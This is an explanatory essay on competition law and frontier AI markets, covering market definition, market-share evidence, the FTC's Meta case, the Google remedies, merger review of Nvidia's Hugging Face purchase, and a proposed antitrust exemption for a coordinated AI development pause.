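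EU law also prohibits abusing a dominant position, not holding one. The economist Cristina Caffarra explains in *The Global AI Conundrum for Antitrust Agencies* (2024) that European authorities must first show significant market power and then conduct that illegally impedes competition. But EU courts generally presume dominance at a market share of about 50 per cent, which is lower than US courts usually require for a monopoly. A dominant firm also has a special responsibility not to weaken competition further, so a contract that is legal for a small rival may be illegal for the dominant firm. In the United States, a lawful monopolist may charge whatever customers will pay. EU law prohibits unfairly high prices, although Caffarra notes that authorities hardly ever enforce this rule.

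The reason customers stay with the leading AI firms therefore matters legally. If they stay because the models are better, the firms have a good defence. If costs leave room for only three developers, those three haven't broken the law merely by outlasting their rivals. Having rich investors isn't an offence either, but signing contracts that keep chips or distribution from rivals could be, even if customers like the product. Many people like Google's search engine, yet federal judges have ruled that Google illegally monopolised both search and advertising markets, as Bloomberg Government's *Meta Wins FTC Antitrust Trial Over Instagram, WhatsApp Deals* notes.

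### The steps of a case

Suppose a developer sells 80 per cent of the AI models that businesses use for programming, and the large cloud companies have agreed not to sell its rivals' models. A US case against it would usually have four steps:

1. **Define the market.** The authority identifies the products that customers would accept instead. If these include cheap open-weight models, the developer's share may be well below 80 per cent.
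2. **Show power.** The authority can try to prove that the developer charges far more than a competitive price. More often, it shows a high market share and barriers that keep rivals out.
3. **Show exclusion.** Rivals also lose sales when a competitor improves its model, so lost sales alone prove nothing. The authority has to show that the cloud contracts kept rivals from customers they could otherwise have won.
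4. **Weigh the benefits.** The developer might argue that the clouds would not have paid for special security without exclusive rights. The authority could reply that a shorter contract would have been enough, or that the harm was greater than the benefit.

Direct proof of market power is rare. In *Federal Trade Commission v. Meta Platforms, Inc.* (2025), the FTC pointed to Meta's large profits as evidence of it. Judge James Boasberg of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia replied that good management, efficiency or successful risky investments could also explain those profits. Profits would be an even worse guide to market power in AI. OpenAI spends more than it earns, but a firm could have power over its customers and still lose money because of what it spends on research.

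### Finding the market for an AI model

The usual way to define a market is the hypothetical monopolist test, which Boasberg illustrated with pencils. If a company that made every pencil could profit by charging about 5 per cent more than the competitive price, pencils are a market. If too many people would switch to pens, the market has to include pens, and the court repeats the test. Authorities commonly use a lasting price rise of 5 to 10 per cent.

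For example, suppose a programming model sells for $10 per million tokens and costs $4 to run. A 5 per cent rise increases the margin from $6 to $6.50, so the rise pays unless the seller loses more than 7.7 per cent of its sales. The general formula for this limit is

L = t/(t + m)

where t is the price rise and m is the original margin, both as fractions of the original price. A 10 per cent rise has a limit of 14.3 per cent. The following table applies the 5 per cent version with invented losses.

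| Models the monopolist controls | Sales lost | Limit | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| One developer's programming model | 12% | 7.7% | Too narrow, because customers move to other frontier models |
| All frontier programming models | 3% | 7.7% | A market |
| The same, after open-weight models improve | 9% | 7.7% | Too narrow, so the market must include open-weight models |

Real data on AI prices are hard to use in this test because it concerns a lasting price rise. Demirer and colleagues estimated a short-run elasticity of 1.11 for hosts of open-weight models. At that elasticity, a host that raised its price by 5 per cent would lose 5.3 per cent of its sales and the rise would be profitable, so a single host would count as a market of its own, which is absurd. But if the long-run elasticity were 3, the host would lose 13.6 per cent of its sales and the rise would be unprofitable.

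Anthropic's margin is also in dispute, with estimates of 45 and 85 per cent. A 5 per cent price rise would become unprofitable if the company lost more than 10 per cent of its sales at the lower margin, or more than 5.6 per cent at the higher one.

Falling prices make a monopolist's overcharge hard to see. Suppose competition would have cut the price of a model from $10 to $5 in a year, and a monopolist cuts it to $5.25. Customers see the price fall by almost half, but they pay 5 per cent more than they would have under competition. The economist Jason Furman argues that easy switching has forced AI companies to pass their gains on to users. He points out in Marginal Revolution's *Jason Furman on AI contestability* (2026) that the standard subscription still costs $20 a month after three years of improvements. But falling costs could have led even a monopolist to offer more for the same price.

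Subsidies cause the opposite problem. If investors cover part of the cost, a 5 per cent rise may only bring the price closer to what a competitive firm would need to charge to survive.

For free products, a court can consider a fall in quality instead of a price rise. A monopolist might show more ads in a free assistant or allow fewer questions a day. But there is no agreed way to measure a 5 per cent fall in an assistant's quality, especially when a new model arrives every few months. A firm could tighten its limits while releasing a better model, leaving some users worse off and others better off.

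The market may also extend beyond AI models. ICLE (2024), a research centre for law and economics, argues that there is no single AI market and that some AI products compete with products that don't use AI. For example, a company that wants a contract translated could hire a human translator instead of using a model.

### What the leaders' shares would mean in court

The choice of market is very important because a share above a legal threshold can make a firm dominant (Schrepel and Auer, 2026, in *Special Issue*). Boasberg noted that the US Supreme Court has never found monopoly power in a firm with less than 75 per cent of its market, while lower courts have usually required between 65 and 80 per cent.

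A market share can be misleading, as new evidence on consumers shows. *Competition in Generative AI* (Egan, Russel and colleagues, 2026) studied card payments by 174 million American consumers. In April 2026, 2.9 per cent paid for at least one major AI service and 2.4 per cent paid OpenAI, so about 83 per cent of paying consumers were OpenAI customers. The next table compares this figure with other 2026 shares from Menlo Ventures, Comscore and OpenAI's own comparison with Google.

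| What counts as the market | Leader | Share | At least 50% | At least 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Business spending on metered access | Anthropic | 55% | Yes | No |
| US prompts to seven assistants | ChatGPT | 50% | Yes | No |
| US consumers who pay for AI | OpenAI | 83% | Yes | Yes |
| Search-like queries to ChatGPT and Google | Google | 83% | Yes | Yes |

OpenAI thus exceeds the Supreme Court's historical minimum in one possible market and is a distant second in another. The 83 per cent figure for paying consumers is also a poor measure of market share, because it counts people who pay two companies once for each. Boasberg preferred time spent to the number of users for this reason. For assistants, the number of prompts would be a rough equivalent of time spent.

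Egan and colleagues found little sign that OpenAI could raise prices much, despite its large share. Only 20 to 45 per cent of customers were still paying the same provider a year later, and switching increased around major releases. In their model of demand, consumers were very sensitive to price and cared much less about which provider they used than about having AI at all. They expect this to limit providers' power over prices unless one gains a lead in quality that others can't match.

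This is better evidence on switching than surveys of enthusiasts, but it covers only paying consumers. Some who cancelled ChatGPT may have gone back to its free version, so OpenAI would have lost their fees without any rival gaining users. The results also don't apply to a business that has built an agent around one model.

*Market Share Analysis for Closed-Weight and Open-Weight AI Models* (Thomas, 2026) examines revenue, tokens, downloads and web traffic as measures of market share. Thomas argues that when none of these covers the whole market, defining the market, measuring shares and assessing power become a single analysis of competition. Authorities would then examine the effects of a firm's conduct directly, and would need more research, especially surveys. This approach suits AI better than false precision about shares, but it makes outcomes harder to predict, because a firm can more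 easily check whether its share is above 50 per cent than foresee how a court will weigh a survey.

### How a changing market defeated the case against Meta

The FTC sued Meta in 2020, alleging that it had protected a monopoly by buying Instagram in 2012 and WhatsApp in 2014. The case depended on a market for "personal social networking" that contained only Facebook, Instagram, Snapchat and a small app called MeWe. By the trial in spring 2025, friends' posts made up 17 per cent of the time Americans spent on Facebook and 7 per cent of the time they spent on Instagram. Short videos from strangers had replaced most of those posts, and TikTok and YouTube offered the same kind of video.

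Boasberg relied heavily on evidence of where users went when they left an app. John List, an economist who testified for Meta, recruited 6,000 people and paid some of them $4 for every hour they cut from Facebook or Instagram, which reduced their use by about two thirds. List divided each app's share of the freed time by its earlier share of the person's time, so that an app would not look like a substitute only because it was already popular. For people who cut back on Instagram, the ratio was 2.7 for TikTok, 2.5 for YouTube, 2.4 for Facebook and 2.1 for Snapchat. TikTok and YouTube therefore looked like closer substitutes than Snapchat, which the FTC had included in its market.

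Bans and outages gave similar results. Nine months after India banned TikTok in 2020, Indians were spending over 60 per cent more time on Facebook, while Facebook use had not changed in a comparison group that List built from other countries.

Meta had about 30 per cent of users' time in a market that included TikTok and YouTube. It had 54 per cent if YouTube was excluded, down from 58 per cent in 2022. In November 2025, Judge Boasberg ruled that neither share made Meta a monopoly. The FTC could not win by proving that Meta had been a monopoly in 2012 or 2020, because the statute it sued under allows an injunction only against a firm that "is violating, or is about to violate" the law.

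The FTC appealed in January 2026. In May, it argued that the judge should have considered whether Meta was a monopoly when the FTC sued, not when the trial took place (Koenig, *FTC Tells DC Circ. That Meta Monopoly Judge Botched Timing*, 2026). More than two dozen state attorneys general support the appeal (Law360, *Federal Trade Commission v. Meta Platforms, Inc*). In August, Meta repeated that friends' posts are now a small part of what its users see (MediaPost, *Meta Fights FTC Bid To Revive Monopoly Charges*, 2026). The appeals court had not yet scheduled a hearing when the Washington Legal Foundation filed a brief for Meta that month (Washington Legal Foundation, 2026). The FTC was still pressing its appeal in October (MediaPost, *FTC Presses To Revive Antitrust Case Against Meta*, 2026).

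The American Antitrust Institute (2026) has asked the appeals court to set the ruling aside, partly because Boasberg gave so much weight to experiments on how people spend their time. The objection has some merit, because someone who can't see a cousin's wedding photos may watch cooking videos instead without considering them a substitute. List's ratios measure where people's time went, but not how much they minded the change.

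Market changes could overtake an AI case even sooner than they overtook Meta's. By Du's rough estimates, OpenAI's share of model inference nearly halved in the three years to early 2026. If the FTC had sued in 2023 and the case had taken as long as Meta's, the evidence would have been badly out of date well before the trial. Even if OpenAI had broken the law in 2023, a court following Boasberg's approach could not have granted an injunction for that violation alone.

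AI has had its own natural experiments. The US government kept Anthropic's best models off the market for weeks in June 2026, and usage records from that period could show whether customers moved to OpenAI and Google, used a weaker Claude model or waited. OpenAI's correction of its billing mistake in November was closer to a real price rise. A court would probably learn more about substitutes from either event than from a list of the models' features.

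### Whether to act before a market tips

People who oppose early action see turnover and falling prices as signs of healthy competition. *Generative AI* (2026), which the consultancy RBB Economics prepared for CCIA, a trade association whose members include AI firms, finds that prices are plunging, that rivals keep overtaking market leaders and that start-ups capture most new revenue from applications. It recommends vigilance rather than broad, pre-emptive regulation. In a white paper about Meta's AI assistant in WhatsApp, ICLE argues that rapid entry makes lasting power hard to predict and that existing law is flexible enough to deal with exclusion.

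Supporters of early action fear that markets will tip, with one firm getting so far ahead that customers and suppliers gather around it and rivals can't recover. Stucke and Ezrachi, in *Antitrust & AI supply chains*, report that many competition officials told them their agencies had missed or underestimated this process in earlier digital markets. The paper argues that keeping a market contestable is far easier than making it contestable again. Caffarra adds that competition among many applications doesn't remove the power of the firms that supply their models.

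Much of the documented turnover is within a small group of firms. Anthropic gained among businesses and Google among consumers, but neither shift put a small newcomer in the lead. CCIA's finding about start-ups is also less reassuring in programming, where frontier firms' own agents now receive most of the spending.

Experts who warn about tipping can be wrong about which markets have tipped. Stucke and Ezrachi wrote that Meta still dominated personal social networks despite the rise of TikTok, a view Judge Boasberg later rejected. If the appeals court upholds his ruling, social networking will be an example of a market that changed without help from a court. A defender of early action could reply that Instagram might have become another strong rival if Meta had not bought it.

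The disagreement is partly about the cost of each mistake. Suppose a market will tip with probability p, early action would prevent this with probability e, tipping would cost customers H, and needless action would cost C. Early action is then worthwhile if

p × e × H > (1 − p) × C

If H is $100 billion, C is $10 billion and e is 50 per cent, acting is better than waiting when the chance of tipping, p, is 20 per cent, because peH is $10 billion and (1 − p)C is $8 billion. Waiting is better when p is 10 per cent, because the amounts are then $5 billion and $9 billion. CCIA and ICLE probably assume a lower p. Stucke and Ezrachi probably assume a higher H, since they think late enforcement fails to restore competition. Nobody can estimate p well enough to settle this. Waiting would give authorities better information, but that helps only if they can still reverse the damage.

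US authorities can act earlier on mergers than on monopolies because the law lets them challenge a purchase that may reduce competition in the future. *AI Antitrust* (Bologa, 2026) reports that the Department of Justice is inquiring into Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face. If a firm grows without buying others, authorities have much more difficulty acting before it has monopoly power.

### Aoki's measures of dynamic competition

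An authority that decides to wait needs to know what to watch. Reiko Aoki, of the Japan Fair Trade Commission and Hitotsubashi University, proposes a dashboard of six indices in *Measuring Dynamic Competition in Digital Markets* (2026). They are meant to reveal whether rivals can still challenge the leaders and whether the leaders are shutting them out. A rough application to frontier AI might look like this:

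| Index | Evidence | Reading |
|---|---|---|
| Market power | HHI for business spending rose from 2,770 to 4,067 in a year | Worrying |
| Entry and scaling | Developers rose from 43 to 85 in 2025, but most newcomers specialised in open-weight models, which earn little | Mixed |
| Innovation | Capabilities have improved faster since 2024 | Reassuring |
| Market mobility | Leading models change often, mostly among the same few firms | Mixed |
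| Switching | About half of AI buyers on Ramp pay both OpenAI and Anthropic | Reassuring |
| Access to strategic inputs | A few companies control chips and cloud capacity | Worrying |

Aoki would give the indices different weights for different technologies and change the weights over time. This is sensible because access to chips matters more for training a frontier model than for building an application. But the weights can decide the result. If each reassuring reading scores 0, each mixed one 1 and each worrying one 2, the average with equal weights is 1.0. Giving innovation half the weight and splitting the rest equally among the other indices lowers the average to 0.6, while giving half to access to inputs instead raises it to 1.4. An authority that chose its weights after seeing the evidence could justify almost any decision, so authorities should publish their weights beforehand.

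The dashboard's main advantage over the HHI is that it can signal a problem before market shares change. If entrants lost access to chips this year, sales figures might not show the damage until the next generation of models.

### Harm to workers as well as customers

An AI firm's power may harm people who are not its customers. Athey and Scott Morton (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence, Competition, and Welfare*, model a supplier that charges a usage fee for each unit of AI and an access fee for using it at all. Usage fees raise the costs of businesses that adopt AI. Access fees keep some businesses out of the market, so consumers have less choice.

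The AI supplier can only charge so much for usage, because a business could employ people instead. Suppose a company used to pay $30 for an hour of work that AI can now do, and the displaced workers' next best job pays $20. The company could hire them back for a little over $20, so the supplier can charge about $20. If a competitive supplier would have charged $2, the company pays $18 more than it would under competition, and the workers earn $10 an hour less than before. Athey and Scott Morton, quoted by Bologa, call this combination of lower wages and higher AI prices a "double harm".

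Capping only one of the fees would not solve the problem. If a government capped the usage fee at $5, the company would save $15 an hour, and the supplier could take much of that through a higher access fee. Athey and Scott Morton find that regulating both fees while helping displaced workers find jobs can raise national welfare.

Their result depends on a supplier with a great deal of power. Falling prices and the behaviour of paying consumers suggest that no AI firm has that much now. But the model shows that willing customers don't guarantee a good outcome for everyone. Every company in the example adopts AI because it saves money, and the supplier doesn't have to exclude anyone, so it would have done nothing illegal under the rule in *Grinnell*.

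### Political and technical power

US courts mostly judge a firm's conduct by its effect on customers, through prices, output, quality and innovation. This standard largely leaves out political influence. Under Supreme Court decisions from the 1960s, lobbying for rules that hurt rivals does not break antitrust law unless the lobbying is a sham. If frontier firms persuaded Congress to require safety tests that only they could afford, small developers might have to close but would have no antitrust claim over the lobbying.

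Competition law is also difficult to apply to technical power, because a model that a firm uses only for its own research has no customers and no price. The hypothetical monopolist test therefore cannot define a market for it. The firm could be far ahead of everyone else technically before it had a measurable share of any market.

Competition law offers more grounds for a challenge when a firm offers its best model only to selected partners. US companies are free to choose their customers, with narrow exceptions. EU law can require a dominant firm to supply an input that rivals can't do without, but it is hard to prove that a model meets that standard while several developers sell similar ones. A court might also accept security as a good reason for the restriction, as Anthropic could have argued for Claude Mythos Preview.

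Some newer laws don't depend on dominance in a single market. The OECD lists concepts that authorities have begun to use, including gatekeepers, bottleneck power and "paramount significance for competition across markets". Caffarra considers Germany's version more promising than ordinary EU enforcement. These concepts fit companies like Google, which can use a phone operating system, a browser and a cloud service to support its AI models. Stucke and Ezrachi similarly argue that the largest technology companies control ecosystems, not only markets.

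Even these laws only address access and competition. They could stop Google from favouring Gemini on Android, but they would not directly limit a firm's influence over elections or military policy. Competition law may reduce that influence indirectly if it leaves more firms with different interests, although rival AI firms can also lobby together. A government mainly worried about political power would need other laws, such as rules on lobbying, campaign money and conflicts of interest.

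## Which competition remedies fit which cause

A remedy can weaken the leading AI firms only if it changes something that keeps them ahead. Banning an exclusive contract doesn't affect a customer who would have chosen the same model anyway, and a subsidy for entrants doesn't change which assistant comes preinstalled on a phone.

| Remedy | Cause it acts on | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Portability and interoperability | Switching costs | Security risks and engineering work |
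| Limits on defaults and bundles | Control of distribution | Lost discounts, and lost income for phone and browser makers |
| Review of mergers and partnerships | Ties between suppliers | Delay, and less money for start-ups |
| Non-discrimination rules | Worse service for rivals | Constant monitoring |
| Separation | An integrated firm's reason to favour itself | Lost benefits of integration |
| Public computing and procurement | Entrants' lack of capital and customers | Public money |

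None of these remedies stops customers from preferring a better model or makes a frontier model cheap to develop. Public computing only moves part of the cost to taxpayers.

The White House sees little need for these remedies. Ryan Baasch of its National Economic Council said in March that concentration in AI "does not seem to be a problem here right now", according to Bloomberg Law's *Antitrust Agencies Should Be Wary of AI Scrutiny, Official Says* (2026). Baasch pointed to at least five frontier labs that keep overtaking each other. This fairly describes the models, but most of the open cases concern chips, cloud computing and distribution.

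### Portability and interoperability

Portability lets customers take their data to another supplier, and interoperability lets different suppliers' products work together. Both lower the cost of switching. Suppose a rival would save a business $1,000 a month, but the current supplier would match the offer after four months. Switching would then save the business $4,000. It stays if switching costs $6,000 but leaves if a common format for its data and settings cuts that cost to $3,000.

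If the supplier expects this, it may match the offer after two months instead. Switching would then save only $2,000, so the business would stay but still get the lower price two months earlier. An authority therefore can't judge this remedy by how many customers switch.

Since September 2025, the European Union's Data Act has required cloud companies to help customers move to a rival, and from 12 January 2027 they may not charge for the move. This should help businesses that choose a model because their cloud offers it. It does little to reduce the work of rewriting instructions and testing results when switching models, since no regulator can make two models respond alike.

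Personal agents need access to a phone's functions as well as to the user's data. In January 2026, the European Commission opened proceedings to specify how Google must give rival AI services the same access to Android features that Gemini has. Google replied that more rules could compromise privacy and security. A hacked agent that can read messages and make payments could do serious damage, but Google also benefits if regulators overestimate that risk.

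### Defaults and the Google search remedies

The most important American remedy for AI distribution so far comes from a case about search engines. Judge Amit Mehta ruled in 2024 that Google had illegally protected its search monopoly, partly by paying phone and browser makers to make it the default. His September 2025 remedies decision also covers generative AI, to stop Google from using similar contracts to win that market. It bars exclusive distribution contracts for Google Search, Chrome, Google Assistant and the Gemini app. It also requires Google to share some of its search index and user data with qualified competitors, which could help an AI assistant that looks up answers on the web.

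Judge Mehta refused to make Google sell Chrome. He also refused to ban payments for default placement, because phone and browser makers depend on that money. The final judgment limited default contracts to one year so that rivals can bid more often. But if Google earns $10 a year from each user of a default and a start-up earns $4, Google can outbid the start-up every time. Google and the government both appealed in early 2026.

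A choice screen, which asks people to pick a product when they set up a device, is a more direct remedy for defaults. Allcott, Castillo and colleagues (2025) tested this on people who used Google on their computers in *Sources of Market Power in Web Search*. Making them choose a search engine raised Bing's share by only about one percentage point. When the researchers paid people to use Bing for two weeks, about a third wanted to keep using it. This suggests that people are more likely to switch after trying a rival than after seeing it on a list. The result may differ for AI assistants, because many people have already tried several.

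Gemini's share of American prompts still rose sharply in the first half of 2026, after Mehta's restrictions began. The rise doesn't prove that the restrictions failed, because Google can still preinstall Gemini on its own phones and promote it in its own products, and its models also improved.

Such cases can take years. In 2018 the European Commission fined Google over Android licences that required phone makers to preinstall Search and Chrome if they wanted its app store. The EU's top court upheld the decision and a €4.1 billion fine only in July 2026 (Law360's *EU Top Court Upholds €4.1B Google Android Fine*).

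Bundles need a different remedy, because a ban could take away a discount that customers like. In September 2025, the Commission accepted Microsoft's commitment to sell its office software at a lower price without the Teams meeting app. A similar rule for AI would let customers pay less for software without the bundled assistant. The rule would achieve little if the saving were small compared with the price of an independent assistant.

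Messaging services can also control distribution. Meta barred general-purpose AI assistants from WhatsApp's business service while offering its own assistant in the app. In December 2025, Italy ordered Meta to suspend the ban, and in February the Commission said it intended to impose similar interim measures. Meta then offered rivals access in Europe for a fee. A high fee could keep them out almost as effectively as the ban, so a right of access may do little for rivals unless the fee is limited.

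### How small companies escape merger review

Merger review can prevent ties between suppliers, but an authority can usually review a purchase only if it meets a legal threshold. Under the EU's main test, the merging firms must have a combined worldwide turnover of more than €5 billion, and at least two of them must each have more than €250 million in the EU. Nvidia has agreed to buy Hugging Face, the site for sharing open models, for $12.93 billion, about 86 times its annual revenue, which Bologa gives as $150 million. The purchase falls below the EU threshold because Hugging Face's revenue is too low.

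Turnover works well for deciding which supermarket deals to review, because a supermarket company with few sales usually has little influence. But Hugging Face gives most of its service away, so its turnover may understate its influence. More than 18 million developers use it, and it hosts over 3 million models, according to *輝達百億美元併購Hugging Face 美國司法部審查影響AI競爭* (方, 2026), an article on a Taiwanese news site. A turnover test could also miss a laboratory with a promising chip design but no customers.

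Germany and Austria also apply thresholds based on a deal's price, €400 million in Germany and €200 million in Austria, if the target has significant activity in the country. American law also uses the value of the deal. Price thresholds would catch more purchases of young AI companies, but also many harmless ones. Investors might put less into start-ups if selling them became slower and less certain.

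Some countries let their authorities review a small purchase that looks harmful. Italy did this in 2024 when Nvidia was buying Run:ai, an Israeli company whose software makes AI chips run more efficiently, and passed the case to the European Commission. The Commission approved the purchase, but Nvidia challenged the Commission's right to review it. The EU court in Luxembourg is due to rule on 16 December 2026.

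If Nvidia wins, the Run:ai purchase will stand because the Commission approved it, but the Commission may lose a way to review deals such as Hugging Face. If the Commission wins, any country with a call-in power could still refer a small purchase to the Commission, which leaves buyers uncertain. A deadline for calling in a deal would reduce that uncertainty.

The court had already narrowed this route in September 2024, when it ruled that countries can't refer a purchase to the Commission if they have no power to review it themselves. Seven countries then withdrew their requests for a review of Microsoft's hiring and licensing deal with Inflection, which the Commission had considered a merger in substance.

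Partnerships can escape review in the same way. In September 2024, the UK's Competition and Markets Authority decided that it couldn't investigate Amazon's partnership with Anthropic because Anthropic's UK turnover was below £70 million and the two companies' combined share of supply was too small. Two years later, Anthropic had revenue of $17 billion in one quarter. Letting the authority revisit such decisions when a partner grows past the threshold would address this problem, but investors could never be quite sure that their deal was safe.

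### Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face

The US Department of Justice is asking whether buying Hugging Face would give Nvidia control of a key distribution point for AI, according to Stan (2026), in *DOJ looks into Nvidia's $12.9B Hugging Face deal, Reuters reports*. This matters most to developers of open-weight models, because Nvidia could make models tuned to its own chips easier to find or use if it controlled where people find them.

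Nvidia says Hugging Face will stay open and continue to support other companies' chips and clouds. An authority could make that promise binding. It could easily notice if Hugging Face removed support for AMD's chips, but would find it much harder to prove that Hugging Face fixed AMD users' problems more slowly or ranked their models lower. Blocking the purchase would make this monitoring unnecessary, though Hugging Face would lose Nvidia's money.

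Bologa reports that European regulators are also examining the promise. Ten civil society organisations have asked them to investigate the deal, fearing that Europe could replace its dependence on other companies' models with dependence on Nvidia's chips.

Hess (2026) notes in *Nvidia under probe by US justice officials over Hugging Face acquisition* that the American inquiry is part of a years-long investigation of Nvidia. 鲍, in *美国司法部质询英伟达收购Hugging Face一事*, relays further Reuters reporting that officials have looked at Nvidia's purchases of Run:ai and of SchedMD, whose software schedules work on supercomputers, and at its licence agreement with the chip start-up Groq. They also want to know whether Nvidia offered customers more chips if they also bought its networking equipment and Groq processors. If it did, a ban on tying these products together would fit better than blocking the Hugging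 Face deal, which would not stop the practice.

As of 29 October, the department had not publicly announced a "second request", a formal demand for documents that normally prevents a deal from closing until the companies comply. Nvidia expects to complete the purchase in the first half of 2027. France's separate antitrust case against Nvidia was almost complete in July, according to Stanciuc (2026), *France's antitrust probe into Nvidia is nearing its end, regulator says*.

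### Equal treatment or separation

A cloud company that also sells AI, or a model developer that also sells applications, may give its own products better service than its rivals. Former Justice Department antitrust chief Gail Slater worries that a dominant cloud company could favour its own AI products through prices or access to computing power. A similar question arises in chips. Bologa cites reports that the FTC is investigating Arm, which licenses processor designs to companies it competes with in data-centre chips.

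A non-discrimination rule would require the supplier to treat its own application and all other customers alike. The supplier could comply by improving rivals' service, but also by lowering the quality of its own or by charging everyone more for access. The authority would therefore have to monitor both prices and quality. It would also need to allow different treatment when there is a good reason, such as when a customer's security is too weak for the most dangerous model.

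Separation goes further by making the supplier sell off its application. The supplier would then have no application of its own to protect or steer users toward. But customers could end up with a worse coding agent, because an agent may work better when the same engineers develop both it and the model. This remedy fits best if frontier firms' coding agents grew because rivals got worse service, rather than because the agents were better.

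In the best-known American case, the government sued the telephone company AT&T in 1974, and AT&T gave up its local networks ten years later. The remedy still mattered by then because those networks had changed slowly, but an AI application might no longer be in use by the end of a similar lawsuit.

The EU's Digital Markets Act tries to avoid such delays by imposing duties on large "gatekeepers" in advance. In November 2025, the Commission opened investigations into whether Amazon's and Microsoft's clouds should count as gatekeepers even though they don't meet the law's usual size thresholds. The industry lobby group ACT | The App Association objects in *Antitrust at a Crossroads* that there is no clear market failure and that blunt rules discourage innovation. The claim that there is no clear market failure is stronger for cloud customers with three good offers than for an application developer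 that depends on one supplier.

### Public computing and procurement

Governments can also help entrants directly. The EU plans to raise €20 billion for up to five AI gigafactories, each with about 100,000 advanced chips. At the speed assumed earlier, one gigafactory could finish a training run of 10²⁶ operations in about 29 days if it did nothing else. That would put a serious model within an entrant's reach. But the leaders also run experiments all year, and the public chips may well come from Nvidia.

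Fixed costs limit what a subsidy can achieve. In the earlier example, the market has room for four firms, each with a fixed cost of $15 billion. If a government helped a fifth firm enter and all five shared the market equally, each would have only $12 billion to cover that cost. Paying only the newcomer's $3 billion shortfall would leave the other four short, and one of them might fail. Covering all five shortfalls would cost $15 billion a year for one additional supplier. The subsidy could be smaller if the market grew, or if the entrant built cheaper models for a field that the leaders neglect.

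Government procurement gives an entrant customers instead of capital. Governments buy a lot of software, and a public contract can reassure private buyers. But price competition for these contracts favours rich firms. In August 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each offered US federal agencies a year's access to their assistants for $1, a price a start-up could hardly undercut. An agency could reserve some work for smaller suppliers or insist on being able to replace the model later, but it might sometimes get a worse model.

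### The exemption for a coordinated slowdown

The remedies so far try to increase competition between AI firms, but some of the leading firms have asked for permission to limit it. *AI Safety Regulation Pushed by OpenAI and Anthropic* (Mills, 2026) reports that Dario Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September 2026, called for antitrust permission so that rivals could coordinate a slower pace of development. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that AI companies have since approached Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption.

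*Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) sets out the safety case for a pause. AI is improving faster than researchers can make it safe or governments can regulate it. A company that stops alone achieves little, because its rivals carry on and one of them takes the lead. Each company may also think itself more careful than the others, which gives it a reason to continue. In a 2023 open letter, tens of thousands of signatories asked all laboratories to pause large training runs for six months, but none did. Anthropic has said it would expect to slow down or pause if the other leading developers verifiably did the same.

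Under US law, courts usually weigh an agreement's benefits to competition against its harms. They condemn some agreements without weighing anything, including most agreements between competitors to limit output. A promise not to develop or release new models looks a lot like one of these. The risk depends on how the pause works:

- If each company decides for itself under public pressure, there is little legal risk, because there is no agreement.
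- If each company signs its own contract with a common auditor who can trigger a pause, the arrangement is easier to defend, but one company's failed safety test still stops another's work.
- If the companies sign a formal agreement with one another, a court might condemn it automatically.

Notification, inspections and penalties make a pause more credible, but they are also evidence of an agreement. And safety might not work as a defence. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the Supreme Court rejected the engineers' argument that their ban on competitive bidding was justified because price competition would endanger the public. Felstead thinks a court might be more lenient about a catastrophic risk to people outside the market. Even so, a company's lawyers would have to consider years of litigation and triple damages.

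The Trump administration objects that the antitrust exemption would be "moat-digging" that protects the leading firms. FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson, giving a personal opinion, said that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that seek an exemption while lobbying for new regulations (Godoy (2026), in *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*).

Frontier AI firms could profit from a pause, so their support for one is weak evidence about their motives. If a pause cut each firm's fixed cost in the four-firm market from $15 billion to $5 billion and customers stayed, each would make a profit of $10 billion a year, even if the pause made nobody safer.

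A pause would preserve the leading firms' advantage if every developer had to stop. If only the leaders had to stop, followers could catch up, and Anthropic itself warns that this could help the least cautious developers. An exemption combined with expensive safety rules for newcomers would protect the leaders most.

Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for an exemption a "ruse". They do not object to safety talks themselves, and instead of an exemption they propose a structure for the talks to use "until real leadership arrives in Washington".

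Most of the antitrust experts in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) also opposed an exemption, but many wanted official guidance. One warned that industries have often used safety as cover for anticompetitive standards. Another thought the agencies lacked the expertise to weigh safety against competition, and that doing so would invite them to weigh any other social goal too. In February, the Department of Justice and the FTC had already opened a public inquiry on possible guidance for collaboration between competitors, according to Arnold & Porter's *Antitrust Agency Insights* (2026).

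Felstead considers a law the cleanest solution, but unlikely to pass soon. If Congress required developers to stop once their models reached a specified level of capability, those that stopped would be obeying the law rather than conspiring. The threshold would be a public decision, although the leading firms would surely lobby over it. Such a law would not bind developers abroad.

AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* considers a more flexible scheme, in which companies' incentives depend on an assessment of the risk they create. Companies would have reason to agree on safer methods even if these were ten times less efficient, and could still advance when they had strong evidence of safety. But risk assessments are subjective, so an incompetent or malicious government could misuse them.

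### Sharing information about threats

Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff introduced a much narrower bill in July 2026. Mills describes it as an antitrust exemption for AI labs that share information about threats. For example, a developer could warn its rivals about a new trick criminals were using to make its model write malicious software. No lab would have to delay a model or sell less, so the usual objection to limits on output doesn't apply.

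Schnabel and Crane (2026), in *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration*, support this kind of protection because fear of antitrust law can deter legitimate security work. Companies already have an antitrust exemption for sharing cybersecurity information, which Lawfare suggested in March as a model for AI. At one stage in 2026, senators had secured a narrow AI exemption in the annual defence bill, according to Gold (2026), in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*.

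Even this exemption needs limits, because a warning about a dangerous capability could reveal when a rival plans to release a model or which customers it is trying to win. Omeed Assefi, then acting head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, raised this concern in April, saying the department wanted a strong American AI industry without unlawful information-sharing (Semafor's *DOJ antitrust chief wants US to be AI giant* (2026)). Companies could send warnings through an independent body that removes commercial details.

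AI firms can also ask the Justice Department for a business review letter, which states how the department views a proposed collaboration. ProMarket, a competition policy publication, recommends this for the security coalition around Claude Mythos, to keep it from becoming a cartel. A letter can address one plan in detail, whereas an exemption has to fit plans that nobody has thought of yet. But a letter does not prevent private lawsuits, and it helps against an urgent threat only if the department replies quickly.

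### Whether breaking up the leaders would start a faster race

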